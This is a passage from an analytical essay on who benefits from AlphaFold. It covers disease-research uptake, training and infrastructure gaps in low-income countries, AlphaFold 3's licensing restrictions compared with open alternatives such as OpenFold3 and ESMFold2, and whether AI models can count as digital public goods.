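Google DeepMind estimates that over 30% of papers citing AlphaFold are about disease research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, using the disease terms in a standard medical index, found a much lower share, 9.4% of papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8% of those that cite it indirectly, through other papers. Among papers that directly cite older, non-AI methods of protein prediction, the share was 28.6%.

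Individual projects still have far to go. Manyika and Hassabis describe melioidosis, a bacterial infection, as deadlier than dengue. Scientists at the National University of Malaysia are trying to understand how it spreads in order to speed up the search for new treatments. In India, researchers at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science are breeding soybeans to resist charcoal rot. Both problems matter in their regions, and both teams chose their own questions. But Manyika and Hassabis do not report that the projects have produced a melioidosis treatment or a resistant soybean that farmers can plant.

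A Google DeepMind page describes a project that AlphaFold helped move from fundamental science to the preclinical stage, which comes before tests in people. On the same page, Renier van der Hoorn, a professor at Oxford, says that identifying and characterising one of the small proteins he studies normally takes four years, but that his group managed 23 in a few months. Developers choose success stories like these for publicity, so these examples don't show how much AlphaFold typically helps.

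The clearest complete example is in basic biology. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, Bouncer, that is essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm. Hill and Stein recount that AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction. The group proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Testing this hypothesis required further experiments in a well-equipped laboratory, and the group published the result in 2024.

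A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from early discovery to approval, so a structure released in 2021 is unlikely to have led to an approved drug already. The lack of medicines is therefore not evidence that free release has failed. But by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's stricter test, whether people are actually in a position to benefit, it has not yet succeeded for patients.

### Training, power and bandwidth

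Some of the people who run the database now argue that opening it was not enough. *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* (Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by staff of EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind and researchers from countries such as Uganda, Mali, Bangladesh and Brazil. It describes a "persistent disconnect between open access and open utility". It also reports that, in Google DeepMind's own analysis of citations, researchers in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented both in developing advanced biological software and in applying it.

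The obstacles they list are mostly mundane. Power supplies fail and internet connections are slow. Where a country has powerful computers, they are often in a few institutions, and outsiders cannot easily use them. Magaña and colleagues note that even the database can be hard to use reliably under these conditions. Instructors and people who can keep the machines running are also scarce.

The article sets out five priorities. The first is shared computing, with teaching materials that work offline or over a slow connection. The others are programmes that train and then mentor local teachers, materials in local languages built around local research problems, a permanent place for the subject in university courses and budgets, and regional networks through which neighbouring countries can help each other. The article emphasises mentoring because experience has shown that one-off workshops rarely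 leave lasting expertise. It does not include a cost estimate or specify who should pay for the programme.

Training for African researchers has begun on a small scale. Nji (2026), in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology*, reports that the non-profit BioStruct-Africa trained 20 researchers to use AlphaFold in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The organisation aims to train and mentor 100 a year for a decade, to build a community of 1,000 structural biologists in Africa working on diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. *Bridging the AI Divide in Drug Discovery* (2026) draws lessons from a two-year programme for African scientists that was based on open-source AI tools.

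Trained scientists also need jobs in their own countries. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* (2025) warns that without laboratories, funding and supportive science policy, African countries will keep losing the structural biologists they train to brain drain. A scientist who learns to use AlphaFold in Nairobi and then moves to Boston still benefits from the free database, but Kenya loses the scientist's expertise.

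## Access to the model as well as its results

Training and faster connections would help more laboratories use the AlphaFold database, but stored structures can't answer every question. Suppose a university laboratory in Uganda is looking for a malaria drug. In seconds, its researchers can look up the structure of the parasite protein they want to block. Then they find a mutated version in patient samples, which the database probably lacks. They can run AlphaFold 2 on the new sequence, although DeepMind did not validate the model for predicting the effects of single mutations. If they suspect that the parasite protein attaches to a human one, and the database doesn't list that complex, they have to run AlphaFold-Multimer.

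Next, a chemist in the group proposes a compound that might block the protein. AlphaFold 2 can't predict how the two would bind, because it only handles chains of amino acids. The laboratory needs AlphaFold 3 or a competing model, and it needs to run the model itself, because nobody could compute in advance how every protein binds every molecule a chemist might invent.

Stored results also become outdated. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that before the 2025 update the database had fallen several years behind UniProt, which limited its coverage of newly described proteins. They cite a preprint by Tsitsa and colleagues, *The AlphaFold database ages*. A laboratory running the model could have predicted a new protein's structure as soon as its sequence appeared, while one that relied on the database had to wait.

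### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021, a week before the database opened. The code came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. The weights were for non-commercial use only until January 2022, when DeepMind moved them to CC BY 4.0, the same licence as the database. DeepMind did not release the training code, so outside researchers built OpenFold, an open reimplementation that others can retrain.

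AlphaFold 3 came out on more restrictive terms. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet, Google's parent, also owns. They described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release its code or weights. Researchers could use it only through a free website that limited them to ten predictions a day and a fixed list of small molecules, which would not have included the Ugandan chemist's new compound.

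Ten scientists in the United States, Switzerland and Denmark, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to *Nature* titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They pointed out that researchers had extended AlphaFold 2 to new tasks because its code was open. With AlphaFold 3, nobody outside the companies could test the claim that it predicts how new drug-like molecules bind. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper did include pseudocode, an outline of the program in words, but turning that into working software would take months. The scientists accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that a paper that disclosed so little belonged on a company website, not in a journal.

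More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Early signatories included researchers in Ghana, India, Brazil and Iran, though the letter was about scientific standards and did not mention poorer countries.

*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial. Myers (2025), in *Who Will Control the Rights to Life-Saving AI-Generated Proteins?*, quotes its call for a conversation "at a time when the majority of global research is privately funded". This argument has some merit, since a company that cannot publish without code may publish nothing, and readers would then learn less. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason, but DeepMind had never said so. According to a *Nature*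 news report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind's own explanation was that the website struck the right balance between access for research and protecting its business interests.

Within days of publication, after more than 500 people had signed the protest, the developers responded by promising to release the model for academic use within six months. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that they did so on 11 November 2024.

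### The terms in force now

At first the AlphaFold 3 code was also for non-commercial use only. It is now licensed under Apache 2.0, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the page that accompanies the software, so companies may use the code freely. But the code can't make predictions without the weights, and the package includes only the code for running the model, not for training it.

Google DeepMind still decides who gets the *AlphaFold 3* weights. Applicants fill in a request form, giving a Google account, an email address at a non-commercial organisation and a public web page that confirms the organisation exists. The company aims to answer within two or three working days, and Boston University tells its researchers to expect a wait of a few hours to a few days. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier tied to the request, and recipients may not share the weights outside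 their organisation. Google DeepMind also runs a free website for non-commercial users, which supports fewer types of molecule than the downloadable version.

The conditions also cover the model's outputs. Researchers may publish and adapt AlphaFold 3 predictions, but nobody may use them commercially or to train a similar model, and anyone who shares them must pass on these terms. This may be why the AlphaFold database, whose licence allows commercial use, does not accept AlphaFold 3 results.

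The Ugandan laboratory would qualify for the weights today. It would have to stop using them on the project if a local drug company began paying for the work, because the terms rule out research on behalf of commercial organisations. The ban applies to a small firm in Kampala as much as to a multinational. The restriction therefore applies when a finding starts to be developed into a medicine, which is also the stage where the free database has so far had the least effect.

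Isomorphic Labs, which co-developed AlphaFold 3, can use it for drug discovery, while outsiders have only restricted access. The company has since built a better system, a drug design engine called IsoDDE, which it does not share. In February 2026, it said IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* set non-commercial conditions similar to AlphaFold 3's for the weights and outputs of AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

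### Open alternatives

The restrictions gave other groups a reason to build similar models. OpenFold3 comes from the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group whose members include drug and biotechnology companies, which have an obvious interest in a model they may use commercially. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) dates its release to October 2025 and describes it as an open-source model that predicts how proteins interact with small molecules, antibodies and nucleic acids. Its developers called that version a preview and were still working to match AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

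In May 2026, Biohub released ESMFold2 together with ESMC, the language model it is built on, which was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences (Biohub, 2026). Biohub is a biomedical institute in California that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded and fund. The release also includes the ESM Atlas, which covers 6.8 billion sequences and contains 1.1 billion predicted structures. Many of the sequences come from microbes in soil and seawater, which the AlphaFold database leaves out. Callaway and Naddaf describe ESMFold2 as fully open source, and Biohub also runs the tools on a free website.

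In Biohub's tests, ESMFold2 was more accurate than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind each other and how antibodies bind their targets. For antibodies, this was true even without the alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold 3 relies on. The researchers then used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the small designs and 15% to 29% of the antibody-based ones worked, depending on the target. These results are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they come from physical tests of the designs.

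Outside scientists were impressed but had reservations. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT told Callaway and Naddaf that the ESM Atlas supplements the AlphaFold database rather than replaces it, and Biohub had not directly compared ESMFold2 with some strong open-source competitors. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 works on proteins unlike any already known, a weakness of the first ESMFold. Biohub's headline comparisons also concern proteins binding to other proteins, so they don't show whether ESMFold2 would help a chemist with a small-molecule drug.

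| Release | Stored results | Use through a website | Code and weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | More than 200 million structures | Free online notebook | Both open | Yes, since January 2022 for the weights |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | No public collection | Ten predictions a day | Neither | No |
| AlphaFold 3, now | No public collection | Free for non-commercial users | Open code, weights on request | Code only |
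| OpenFold3 | No public collection | Through NVIDIA | Both open | Yes |
| ESMFold2 | 1.1 billion structures | Free | Both open | Yes |
| IsoDDE | None | None | Neither | Isomorphic Labs and its partners |

Who paid for each model explains much of the table. Biohub has a philanthropic funder and doesn't need to sell anything. Alex Rives, who led the ESMFold2 work, previously co-founded the company EvolutionaryScale. Its *Community License Agreement* limited the open version of its earlier model, ESM3, to non-commercial organisations.

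### The case for holding back

The commercial argument for keeping a model private is that somebody has to pay for the work that follows a prediction. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). It plans to use part of the money to take its first drug candidates into clinical trials. Investors might have offered much less if every competitor had the same model.

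That is a good argument for drugs with paying customers. But Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that its internal programmes are in oncology and immunology, so the money funds little work on diseases that mainly affect the poor. A developer could protect most of its revenue and still allow commercial use by firms in low-income countries and by any firm working on neglected diseases. Drug companies already license some patents this way for poorer countries through the Medicines Patent Pool. The AlphaFold 3 terms contain no such exception. The commercial case for restricting AlphaFold 3 has also weakened now that Isomorphic has a better model.

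Misuse is a more serious reason for caution. A database contains only the predictions its owners chose to publish, but users can run a model on whatever inputs they like, and a tool that helps design medicines could also help someone who wants to cause harm. A developer who discovers a danger later can close a website but cannot recall weights, although the identifier in each copy of AlphaFold 3 might help Google trace a leak.

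Holding back one model achieves little while comparable ones are freely available, as critics of secrecy can point out, but that argument would also excuse every release after the first. It better supports an agreement among developers on which capabilities are too dangerous to publish. DeepMind's later release of AlphaFold 3 to academics suggests that it did not consider the model that dangerous. There is also a precedent for partial release. In 2023 DeepMind published the predictions of AlphaMissense, a model that estimates which human mutations cause disease, but kept the weights.

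AlphaFold 3 can run on inexpensive rented processors, which weakens the most important objection for benefit sharing, that poor laboratories could not run an open model. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran the model on six kinds of processor rented from Google's cloud service. The most powerful cost $10.98 an hour and the cheapest $0.85, so a hundred hours on the cheapest would cost $85. Changing the processor often changed which of several near-identical candidates the model ranked first, but the predicted structures barely changed. The predicted position of a drug-like molecule switched between correct and incorrect in only 3.3% to 3.7% of cases, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the random starting number.

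These inputs were fairly small, but a laboratory also needs a way to pay a foreign cloud company and someone who can set up the software. For a modest project, the lack of a skilled person is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of the chip. Training a new model remains far beyond the means of most universities anywhere.

Pazienza's study also illustrates the kind of access the protesters wanted. It required 20,983 separate runs and control over the hardware and settings. At the original limit of ten predictions a day, the runs would have taken nearly six years.

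### Hosted models and free computing

Developers can widen access to a model without releasing its weights, for example by running it for users. The drug-discovery system described in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) uses OpenFold3 and several other models that NVIDIA hosts, so its users don't need their own chips to run them. Hosting also lets the operator screen requests and raise usage limits for universities in poorer countries at little cost. However, the operator can withdraw the service, and a laboratory may not want to send an unpublished drug candidate to another company's servers.

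Free computing works better for researchers who want to modify a model or test it thoroughly. For example, *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) credits the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a US programme that gives researchers computing time. Few low-income countries could afford an equivalent, so an international version would need outside money. A developer could also keep a model private for a fixed period and then open it fully. AlphaFold 3 did this only in part, since the weights came out after six months but the commercial restrictions stayed.

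### Whether a model can be a digital public good

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body founded in 2019, certifies software, data, content and AI systems that anyone may reuse for development as digital public goods. They must meet nine requirements, including an open licence, clear ownership, respect for privacy, protection against harm and relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals. The Alliance's registry held 241 entries by early 2026.

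No AI system had been fully certified as a digital public good, according to the foreword of *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026). They report that a handful were under tentative review in late 2025, delayed by questions about training data and evidence of safety. Drawing on a policy review, expert interviews and a survey, they argue that AI systems fit the standard badly because developers often cannot share or even fully trace their training data, because nobody can tell from the code how a model will behave, and because most harm happens when people use a system rather than when they release it.

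An expert group convened by the alliance and UNICEF recommended a pass-or-fail test for models, based on the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. That definition requires permission to use the system for any purpose, along with the weights, the code for training and running it, and detailed information about the data. The limits on how AlphaFold 3 may be used are enough to make it fail. AlphaFold 2 would probably fail too, because DeepMind did not release the training code. The AlphaFold database, however, has the kind of licence that the standard accepts for open content.

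Stinckwich and colleagues prefer to treat openness as a matter of degree, recording separately how far a developer has opened the code, weights, data and documentation. They also want public funding for computing and for local experts who can evaluate models. In the survey of 37 people, respondents in countries less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local languages and training. Such a small survey is weak evidence about whole regions, but the result fits the obstacles that AlphaFold's users report.

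### Mathematics without the model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. This resembles releasing the AlphaFold database without AlphaFold 2's weights. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

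Withholding the model hinders verification less in mathematics than in biology. A reader can check a proof line by line, whereas confirming a predicted structure may take months of laboratory work. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026.

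But OpenAI chose which problems to give the model. A mathematician in Kampala can study the proofs and build on them, just as a biologist there can download a protein structure. If her own problem was not among the 4,000, she cannot run the model on it.
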